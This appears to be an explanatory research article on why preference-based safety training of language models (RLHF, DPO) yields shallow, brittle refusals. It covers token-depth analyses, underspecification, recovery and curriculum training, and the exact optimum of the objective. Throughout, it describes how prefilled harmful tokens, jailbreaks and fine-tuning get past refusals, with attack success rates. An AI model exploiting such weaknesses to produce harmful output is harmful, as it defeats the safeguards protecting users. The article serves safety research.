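# Does preference-based safety training find brittle local optima?

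## What does it mean to call safety training a local optimum?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers make these models safe largely through *preference training*. People or other models pick the better of two replies, and training changes the weights to make that kind of reply more likely. For a harmful request, the better reply is usually a refusal.

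Models given preference-based safety training refuse most harmful requests in ordinary tests, but unusual wording, a new setting or a little further training can still bring the harmful replies back. One explanation is that training has stopped at a *local optimum*, a term from optimisation for a setting of the weights that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. People use the phrase loosely for at least three different claims about what went wrong, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

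### From raw text to a refusal

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and turning the result into a reasoning assistant took about nine more.

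Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a request, it may answer, or it may continue with a second request, as a web page would. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) addresses this by training the model further to imitate example replies, token by token. But nothing in the imitation objective distinguishes right from wrong. As *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out, the same objective can teach a model to draft a helpful tutorial or a phishing email.

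Preference training adds the missing comparison. Its two main forms are *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form and preference training teaches taste. Many developers now add a further stage of reinforcement learning in which a program, such as a unit test, checks the answer. The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and then this stage. Such a program can check a sum but cannot easily judge an open-ended reply, which is why *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps a stage of RLHF.

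### The two objectives

RLHF begins with a reward model, a separate network that gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* a single score, r(x, y). It is trained on human choices between pairs of replies. These choices are usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if reply 1 leads by 2 points, it is about 88%.

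The language model then trains to maximise

```
E[ r(x, y) ]  −  β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )
```

Here θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with those weights gives reply y to prompt x. E is an average over training prompts and the replies the model writes to them. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the starting point for preference training, normally the SFT model. The *KL divergence*, KL, measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the new model's own replies, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

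Suppose the reference model responds to a harmful request with one fixed refusal half the time and one fixed harmful answer the other half. The refusal scores 1 and the harmful answer 0. A model that always refuses raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07, much less than the 0.5 gain in reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the replies from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

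The same paper introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective has a known formula, and Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula around so that it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss, a number for training to push down:

```
L_DPO = − E[ log σ( β·log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
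                  − β·log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]
```

The average is now over a dataset of prompts x, each with a preferred reply y_w (the "winner") and a rejected reply y_l (the "loser"). The other symbols keep their meaning. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a preferred refusal and halves that of the rejected harmful reply, then at β = 0.1 the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the size of one ratio relative to the other, so it also falls when both replies become less likely, as long as the loser's probability drops by a larger factor.

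In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, but they approach it differently. RLHF scores new replies that the model generates during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. RLHF also applies a KL penalty throughout training, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that in DPO the penalty holds only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the model on the way there.

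### A landscape with one weight

A *loss landscape* is the loss at every possible setting of the weights. (For RLHF, flip the sign of the objective, so that a high reward becomes a low loss.) Imagine a model with a single weight w, whose loss is the lower of two curves:

```
0.30 + 4·(w − 1)²     and     0.10 + 0.25·(w − 4)²
```

This landscape has two valleys, with floors at w = 1, where the loss is 0.30, and w = 4, where the loss is 0.10. The ridge between them peaks at a loss of 1.58, near w = 1.57. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves w a little downhill at each step. From w = 0.5 it reaches w = 1 and stays there, because any small step from that point increases the loss. This makes w = 1 a *local minimum*. From w = 3 it reaches w = 4, the *global minimum*, which is the lowest point in the whole landscape.

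The valleys also differ in shape. *Curvature* is how fast the slope changes, and it is 8 in the narrow valley at w = 1 but only 0.5 in the wide valley at w = 4. Moving w by 0.2 from the bottom raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.46 in the narrow valley, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 in the wide one. The narrow valley has a *sharp* minimum and the wide one a *flat* minimum.

With billions of weights, the curvature depends on the direction of the push. The Hessian matrix H collects all the second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, define sharpness this way. Close to a minimum θ*, they approximate the loss by the many-weight version of a parabola:

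```
L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ · (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)
```

The width of a basin is different from its depth. In a wide basin the loss rises slowly in most directions, while a deep basin has a floor far below its surroundings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that large models tolerate random changes to their weights over a broad region but are consistently sharp in the worst-case directions. Any claim that a model sits in a sharp minimum should therefore include the direction in which the weights are changed.

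### Three claims in one phrase

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) uses "local optimum" for safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the optimisation itself causes some of the fragility, so better data alone cannot fix it.

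The valley at w = 1 is both higher and sharper than its neighbour. This makes it a slightly misleading picture of safety training, where a solution can have one of these faults without the other.

Taken literally, calling safety training a local optimum means that training is stuck at weights that score worse on its own objective than other weights would. Evidence for this would be a second set of weights, trained on the same data for the same objective, with a clearly better score that the original run never reaches, however long it continues. Researchers can look for this by repeating the training from different starting points or with different step sizes and comparing the final losses.

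Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the RLHF objective is non-concave, so there is no general guarantee that training which keeps improving the objective will reach the global optimum. This holds even for a toy policy with one adjustable number per prompt and reply. Their main theorem shows that training can also be very slow. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the replies that the language model is likely to write, the objective is nearly flat and training makes little progress, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The minimum time for a fixed gain scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so with everything else equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. A developer who stops a run on such a plateau may think training has finished when it has not reached even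 a local optimum.

*Flatland* (2026) reports that some failed runs of classification networks with large step sizes ended at the flattest points possible. These were saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Training can therefore get stuck somewhere other than a local minimum, and a flat point is not necessarily a good solution.

More fundamentally, the claim that safety training gets stuck in a local optimum implies only that the model does worse than it could *on the training data*. It doesn't explain why a model that looks safe on that data fails elsewhere, unless we also assume that the better optimum would hold up better outside training.

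A different claim is that the minimum is too *sharp*. If the floor of the narrow valley is lowered to 0.10, level with the wide one, both minima have the same training loss. A push of 0.2 still raises the loss to 0.26 in the narrow valley but only to 0.11 in the wide one. Evidence of sharpness would be a small change to the weights that damages refusals far more than an equally large change does in a comparison model with the same training loss. A controlled experiment that kept the data fixed, trained one model towards lower curvature, and tested whether its refusals survived weight changes better would be more convincing.

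A large Hessian eigenvalue is not enough to show that training is stuck, because a minimum can be both sharp and global. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can be trained to make ab equal 1, with loss (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 100, b = 0.01 give identical outputs for every input, but the largest eigenvalue is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) cites a general result from 2017 that good minima of deep networks can be arbitrarily sharp. The exactly solvable model in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) has infinitely many global minima of varying sharpness, and stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time) always selects the same level of sharpness among them.

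The remaining possibility is that the objective is *underspecified*, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well and training arrives at one of them, often an easy one. Suppose the toy landscape has a second weight v that has no effect on the training loss. Every point with w = 4 then has a loss of 0.10, whatever v is. If v governs the reply to prompts unlike any in the training data, some of those points are safe to use and others are not, even though their training loss is the same. Training is not stuck in this case, and the loss is completely flat along v, with zero curvature.

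D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offered a practical test of the idea. Researchers train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They check that the models score alike on held-out data similar to the training data, then run stress tests on unfamiliar data. If the models' stress-test results differ, the training data did not determine the behaviour. If the models all fail in the same way, D'Amour and colleagues would suspect a structural fault, in which models can score well by relying on the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports differing results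 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

However, the seed test can mislead when one solution is so easy to find that every run reaches it. All seeds then give similar results, and underspecification looks like a structural fault. To check whether a better-behaved model could score just as well on the *original* objective, researchers can add examples that separate the two solutions, retrain, and measure the original score again. If the score is unchanged, the original objective already allowed the better solution. A lower score suggests that the objective rewarded the fault.

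Underspecification becomes a safety problem when solutions that agree in training behave differently in use. Having many equivalent solutions is harmless in itself. For example, Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal language model.

### Three kinds of shift

A *shift* is a difference between training and use. It can lie in the prompts, in the setting or in the weights.

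The prompts shift when a user asks in Welsh, or in misspelt slang, for something that the training examples covered in standard English. The setting shifts when an office connects a chat model to its email and calendar, and the model takes a series of actions instead of writing one reply. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* attributes part of the difficulty in this setting to preference training itself, which reduces complicated values to single scores for single-turn replies. The weights shift when a shop, with no harmful intent, trains the model further on its own customer-service transcripts.

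*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured a shift of this last kind by training five copies of a model on the same ordinary data with different seeds. The most extreme case was a small Llama model trained for four passes through a public instruction dataset, where harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that spread comes from randomness in how the models sampled their replies, but repeating the same training recipe clearly does not produce a fixed level of safety.

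The three claims lead to different predictions about these shifts. Sharpness concerns the weights, so it applies directly to further training. Applying it to a strangely worded prompt requires the additional argument that a model sensitive to changes in its weights is also sensitive to changes in its input. Underspecification applies most directly to unfamiliar prompts and settings, which the training data did not cover. It can also matter for further training, because a later stage may change v a lot without changing the results of a safety test that resembles the original data.

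## Why does training change mainly the first words of a reply?

The best-known argument that safety training finds a local optimum starts with an experiment on models that had received no safety training. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests, covering eleven kinds of misuse, to the base versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They began each reply with a stock refusal phrase and let the model continue it. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished reply was harmful.

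| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's reply with a few words of refusal therefore achieved most of the effect of safety training. The safety-trained chat versions, with no words supplied, gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the same requests. The supplied words have this effect because base models learn from ordinary text during pretraining that someone who begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfill it.

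Training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a refusal phrase at the start of a reply, without changing anything else. The chat models do open their replies in very uniform ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. This solution is the local optimum that Qi and colleagues have in mind, and they call safety training that stops there *shallow alignment*.

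Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 7B from early 2024, so both are old models. Some of the later work covers newer models, but none of it covers frontier models.

### The change, token by token

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model to see how far into a reply safety training changes the model's predictions. They paired the 330 requests with harmful answers from another model. At each position in an answer, both models receive the request and the answer so far, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures how much training has changed the model at that position.

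Suppose only two next tokens matter, one that refuses and one that goes along with the request. At the first position the base model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the chat model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is

```
0.98 · ln(0.98/0.20)  +  0.02 · ln(0.02/0.80)  ≈  1.48
```

Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the base model assigns a probability of 0.10 to abandoning the answer and 0.90 to continuing it, while the chat model assigns 0.12 and 0.88. The divergence at that point is about 0.002, so the two models are almost the same there, although they differ greatly at the start of the reply.

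The real measurements followed this pattern in both model families, starting high over the first few tokens and then dropping much lower. Consistent with this, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the amount of harmful text already in the reply grew.

The divergence alone is weak evidence about safety, because it shows that two models differ at some position but not which of them is safer there. The behavioural test makes the finding convincing.

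Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from a divergence of about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. Outsiders can measure this divergence only on open models, because they need the base model's probabilities as well as the chat model's. *SafeSteer* (2026) presents a method that searches for the tokens that carry a model's safety behaviour. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the method mostly returned line breaks, a failure the paper attributes to shallow alignment in that model.

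### Why the later tokens get so little training

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern through what the model encounters during training.

Nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then breaks off to refuse, so the refusals in the SFT examples start at the first word, and no example shows a recovery. Early in RLHF, some of the model's replies begin harmfully and receive low rewards, so it learns to open with a refusal. Once it nearly always does this, it almost never produces harmful continuations that a low reward could correct.

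A small example shows how quickly the signal fades. Let p be the probability that the reply opens harmfully. After a harmful opening, let q be the probability that the model goes on to give the harmful answer, and 1 − q the probability that it turns back and refuses. A safe reply earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one 0. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average reward is 1 − pq. Now compare a model that almost always carries on (q = 0.9) with one that almost always recovers (q = 0.1):

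| p, chance of a harmful opening | Average reward, q = 0.9 | Average reward, q = 0.1 | Gain from learning to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.9991 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 |

The gain from recovery is proportional to p. By the last row it is 500 times smaller than in the first, and in 10,000 sampled replies only about ten open harmfully. Yet if anything puts the model past its opening, the q = 0.9 model gives the harmful answer nine times in ten. (The KL penalty is also an average over the model's own replies, so it too puts little weight on what follows a rare opening. This matters for the exact optimum of the objective, which need not be where training stops.)

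This is the plateau described earlier, where the model's likely replies all earn nearly the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that, for any single prompt, the size of the expected reward gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 in the first row to 0.03 in the last.

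The same paper tested GPT-2 and T5, which are small and now very old models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low reward and almost no variation in it, and reinforcement learning made little headway on them. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not fix this, but a short phase of SFT did. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. An SFT gradient depends on the written example, whether or not the model would ever have produced it, so a developer can use SFT to teach the model about situations it no longer gets itself into.

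The explanation from Qi and colleagues covers SFT and RLHF but does not obviously cover DPO. DPO data contain complete harmful replies as the rejected half of each pair, so a DPO run does process the later harmful tokens.

One reason is that the loss uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model can make a harmful reply unlikely by making only its first few tokens unlikely. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability 0 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has probability 1. The full reply then has probability 0, although nothing after the first token has changed. DPO also scales the gradient from each preference pair by σ(−β·gap), where the gap is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, this factor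 is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the gap reaches 30. If the opening tokens supply most of that gap, the pair then provides little gradient for changing the later tokens.

The differences between preferred and rejected replies in the training data may also be concentrated near the start. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the replies in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on the shortened versions. They concluded that the early tokens often contain what distinguishes a preferred reply.

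### Two later accounts

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base model's *autoregressive consistency*, its tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the rest of it fairly well, and training on tokens that a model already predicts well changes the model little.

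The mathematical argument relies on a strong version of this claim. For every prompt and reply in the safety data, and for any ε > 0, there is some position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The assumption covers harmful replies as well as refusals, so the account extends to DPO.

The first step concerns the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, changing the logits barely changes the output. If a constant C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights, then at every position after t_c the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

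```
C · √(2ε)
```

At ε = 0.01, this is 0.14·C. A second proposition extends the bound to the SFT and DPO losses, so the dominant contributions to their first training step must come from positions up to t_c.

The theorem extends this from one step to K steps of gradient descent. The late positions change little in the first step, so they stay predictable, so they change little in the second, and so on. It needs bounds on the slopes and second derivatives along the way, a bound G on the size of the loss gradient, and a small enough step size η:

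```
η  ≤  ( √(ε + ε₂) − √ε ) / ( α·K·G )
```

Here ε₂ is the amount of change allowed at late positions, and α is a constant built from the bounds on the derivatives. Under these conditions, the next-token probabilities at late positions are within ε₂ of the base model's.

The step-size condition limits the theorem to training that stays close to the base model. One step moves the weights by at most ηG, so K steps move them by at most ηKG, and the condition caps ηKG at a fixed number however large K is. A longer run with ordinary step sizes may exceed this cap, and then the theorem's conclusion may or may not hold.

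The consistency assumption is also much stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give to the next token of refusals and harmful answers. This probability rises sharply after the first few positions and then levels off at around 0.5. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. That is fair as a description of language, but at ε = 0.5 the bound becomes C·√1 = C, so it no longer predicts any suppression. The direction of the effect is plausible for any softmax model, but the proof does not establish its size in real models.

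Bach and colleagues call the problem *incomplete learning*. They argue that the training signal weakens along the reply because later tokens depend on more context, which dilutes their gradients, and because early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. They propose this mechanism but don't prove a theorem comparable to the one from Lyu and colleagues.

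The evidence comes from counts of *base-favoured tokens*, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts, there were about 45 of these at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation and formatting.

The number of base-favoured tokens is an odd sign of incomplete learning, because even perfect safety training would produce some. Probabilities sum to 1, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and any token made less likely counts as base-favoured. The count is also highest at the start of the reply, where training changed the most. Some of the difference may come from the change of release, since the analysis compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model.

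In a more informative experiment, the same group lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing. Harmful replies to one type of attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0 to 66.8. Since the adjustment only amplifies existing differences, the small differences later in a reply seem to favour refusal but to be too weak to cause it. Training a version of this adjustment into the weights cut attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

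### Training refusals that reach further

If the problem is that the model never practises recovering from a harmful start, the obvious remedy is to write examples of recovery by hand. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches abruptly to a refusal. The refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in half of the training draws and at the start, as usual, in the rest. They also mixed in harmless requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its general behaviour.

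Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on this mixture raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions in the reply. When a reply already contained five harmful tokens, the attack success rate (ASR, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful reply) fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty harmful tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For attacks that optimise the prompt, ASR fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests.

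The training did little harm to the model's general abilities. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8 to 49.5, and mathematics and coding scores changed by less than half a point. However, the model remained vulnerable to deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also had to start from a finished chat model because Meta had not published its training pipeline, so the experiment does not show what recovery examples would do in the original safety training.

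Recovery training protects best at the points in a reply where the model practised recovering, though some of the protection carries over to other points. Lyu and colleagues repeated this kind of training and tested it with 25 harmful tokens at different points in the reply. Ordinary refusal training left ASR at about 75% wherever the tokens came. Recovery training at the start of replies reduced it to 3.8% at the start but only to 18.4% at later points. Training that covered later points reduced it to 6.5% at the start and 2.7% at later points.

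Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed replies beyond the first words without writing any recovery examples. They kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the data. For each preference pair, they compared the untrained model's reply with the safe and unsafe replies, and counted the pair as easy if the model's reply was closer to the safe one. They then trained the model in three stages from easy to hard, adding harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, they used the newly trained model as the reference model.

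They tested this on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. To measure depth, they recorded how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in held-out unsafe replies. The total reduction over a reply was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

The baseline drop of 3.3 in log-probability is also large, making a token about 27 times less likely. Standard DPO therefore already had a considerable effect well past the opening, so it would be too strong to say that it changed only the first few tokens of these models' replies.

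Harmful replies on unfamiliar prompts fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average attack success rate over five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. General-knowledge and common-sense scores changed by at most about three points, and the three models refused almost no harmless requests. One of them, Yi-1.5-9B, began to write worse replies under the full training schedule and needed a shorter one. Kumar and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) rather than all the weights, and their main experiments started with models whose safety training had been removed. Results for a full training run on a large model could differ.

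Safety training may also be able to use this shallowness. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that if a short span at the start of a reply decides the rest, the model should use that span to make an explicit decision. Their models first write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, the average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B.

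The effect of training was still uneven along the output. It spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training also led to more refusals of harmless requests, which on one test rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. A front-loaded solution can evidently be much sturdier than a stock refusal phrase, but in this case it was also too cautious.

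### A barrier or a very gentle slope?

Taken literally, "local optimum" means that a barrier separates the shallow solution from one that scores better on the same objective. The explanation from rare sampling does not require a barrier. In the last row of the reward example, the average reward rises steadily from 0.9991 to 0.9999 as q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the slope is so slight that training hardly moves along it. A barrier could still exist in a real network, because the same weights affect many behaviours at once, but the argument gives no reason to expect one.

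Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the shallow solution is the optimum of the standard objective. The proof tracks the expected harm of a reply as each token is added. The gradient at a position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first k tokens fully determine the harm, later choices don't change it and their gradient is exactly zero. Young calls k the *harm horizon*. Better optimisation would not help, because changing tokens beyond that point would not improve the objective.

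The exact version holds only if the harm score ignores everything after position k, because a language model gives every continuation some probability. This is demanding, since a reply that starts harmfully and then turns back would have to score as badly as one that carries on. A judge that gives credit for turning back breaks the condition. In that case only Young's weaker bound applies, under which the gradient shrinks with the square root of the *harm information*, the variance in harm that a token's choice accounts for. In the reward example, the later choice has harm information p·q·(1 − q). At q = 0.9, this falls from 0.045 to 0.00009 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.001, which is tiny but not zero.

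The term "local optimum" doesn't fit well whether the horizon is exact or approximate. If it is exact, no deeper solution scores better on the objective. If it is only approximate, training may be able to reach a better solution by continuing down a nearly flat slope.

Young proposes adding a penalty to the objective whenever the model gives too little probability to refusal words after harmful text. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution adds the strength of the penalty to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 raises that to about 60%, with a KL divergence of about 2.1 at that position. The recovery examples from Qi and colleagues also add a requirement to the objective, so their success shows that a chat model can easily reach a deeper solution under a different objective, but not whether a barrier stood in the way under the old one.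 Testing for a barrier would require measuring the original loss at a series of weight settings between the original chat model and the one trained on recovery examples, and checking whether the loss rises along the way.

The curriculum results come closer to a test, because one comparison method changed only the order and frequency of the pairs. With the same data, the same loss and a fixed reference model, it still cut harmful replies on unfamiliar prompts by an average of 9.7 percentage points, so the way pairs are presented clearly affects where training ends up. But on held-out pairs resembling the training data, even the full curriculum improved accuracy by only one to three points. This contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data fits underspecification.

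Another possible explanation is that the standard DPO runs stopped earlier on the same optimization path, since the full curriculum separated safe from unsafe replies by about 2.5 times their margin. Replacing the reference model after each stage also loosens the KL constraint. In the ideal case, three stages on the same rewards permit as much movement as one stage with β a third as large. A longer standard run, and another with a smaller β, would help distinguish these explanations.

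## Would the exact optimum of the preference objective be safer?

If the only fault of safety training were that it failed to reach the optimum of its objective, a perfect optimiser would fix it. For the RLHF objective, we can work out what that optimiser would produce without building it, because the exact optimum has a known formula.

### The formula

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that training could set the probability of every reply y separately. The objective for that prompt is

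```
Σ_y  π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]
```

Rafailov and colleagues solve this by moving the reward inside the logarithm. They define a new distribution

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref·exp(r/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then becomes

```
β·log Z(x)  −  β·KL( π ‖ π* )
```

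Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique global optimum.

As a function of the probabilities, the objective has no local optima besides the global one, because the reward term is linear and the KL penalty is convex. The non-concavity that Razin and colleagues warned about appears only when training adjusts weights or logits, which determine the probabilities indirectly.

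The *support* of a model is the set of replies it gives a probability above zero. With finite rewards, exp(r/β) is always positive, so the optimum has the same support as the reference model. It makes harmful replies rarer but never removes any of them. This is because the slope of the KL penalty grows without limit as a reply's probability approaches zero, so giving a removed reply a small enough probability always improves the objective.

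### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a harmful request with a harmful reply 20% of the time and a refusal 80% of the time. The reward model scores the refusal 5 points higher, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would choose it 99.3% of the time. With β = 1, the odds of the harmful reply at the optimum are

```
(0.20 / 0.80) · e⁻⁵  ≈  0.0017
```

The probability of the harmful reply is therefore about 0.17%, more than a hundredfold reduction. But a service that answers such requests 1,000 times has about an 81% chance of giving the harmful reply at least once (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that always refused would score slightly lower on the objective than the optimum does, at 4.7769 against 4.7785.

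Suppose a second prompt is worded so that the reward model fails to detect the harm and scores both replies equally. The exponential factors then cancel, and the harmful reply stays at 20% even at the exact optimum.

The result also depends heavily on β:

| Reward lead of the refusal | Harmful reply at the optimum, β = 1 | Harmful reply at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17% | less than 10⁻²⁰% |
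| 1 | 8.4% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | 40% | 99.98% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the probability left on the harmful reply in the top row is too small to matter, so the fact that it never reaches zero is a weak argument that the optimum is unsafe. The bottom two rows are more worrying because a smaller β has no effect when the reward model scores the two replies equally, and makes the harmful reply almost certain when the reward model scores it slightly higher.

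Finite rewards are also an assumption, and it fails if every judgement in a DPO dataset favours the refusal. The loss then keeps falling as the margin between the two replies grows, so no finite margin is optimal. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to overfitting when preferences are this one-sided. The ideal solution does then push the probability of the harmful reply to zero, but only for the prompts and replies in the data.

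### What the formula leaves out

The proof from Rafailov and colleagues assumes that a model can assign any probabilities to the replies to each prompt, independently of other prompts. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one changes the replies to others. Refusals learned on plainly worded requests may carry over to the request that the reward model misjudged, and lower the probability of the harmful reply to well below 20%. But learning to comply with harmless requests can also make the model more willing to comply with harmful ones that resemble them.

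The formula also covers only prompts that appear in training. The objective is an average over those prompts, so every possible behaviour on any other prompt scores the same. This is complete underspecification, and what the model does on those other prompts depends on the weights shared across prompts and on where training started.

DPO leaves more of the model's behavior undetermined than RLHF does, because its dataset also limits which replies the model can learn from. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result about *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the replies a model might write. Offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the optimal model only if their data cover the replies of every possible model, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage of only the optimal model's replies. A reply missing from a fixed dataset provides no gradient of its own, but an online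 method can generate and score it.

### Do the formal limits prove that harm must remain?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) generalize the observation about support by defining safety training as *support-preserving* if every reply that was possible before it remains possible afterwards. They then add a filter that can query the model at most q times per prompt before selecting an output. According to their proposition, if some harmful replies remain possible, there is a constant c_q > 0 below which no such filter can bring the rate of harmful outputs.

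The floor can only hold for filters that must return one of the model's own replies, since a filter that could substitute a fixed refusal would let no harm through. A floor above zero may also be tiny. If a model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time and a perfect filter picks the best of 16 independent samples, harm gets through only when all 16 are harmful, which happens about seven times in a trillion.

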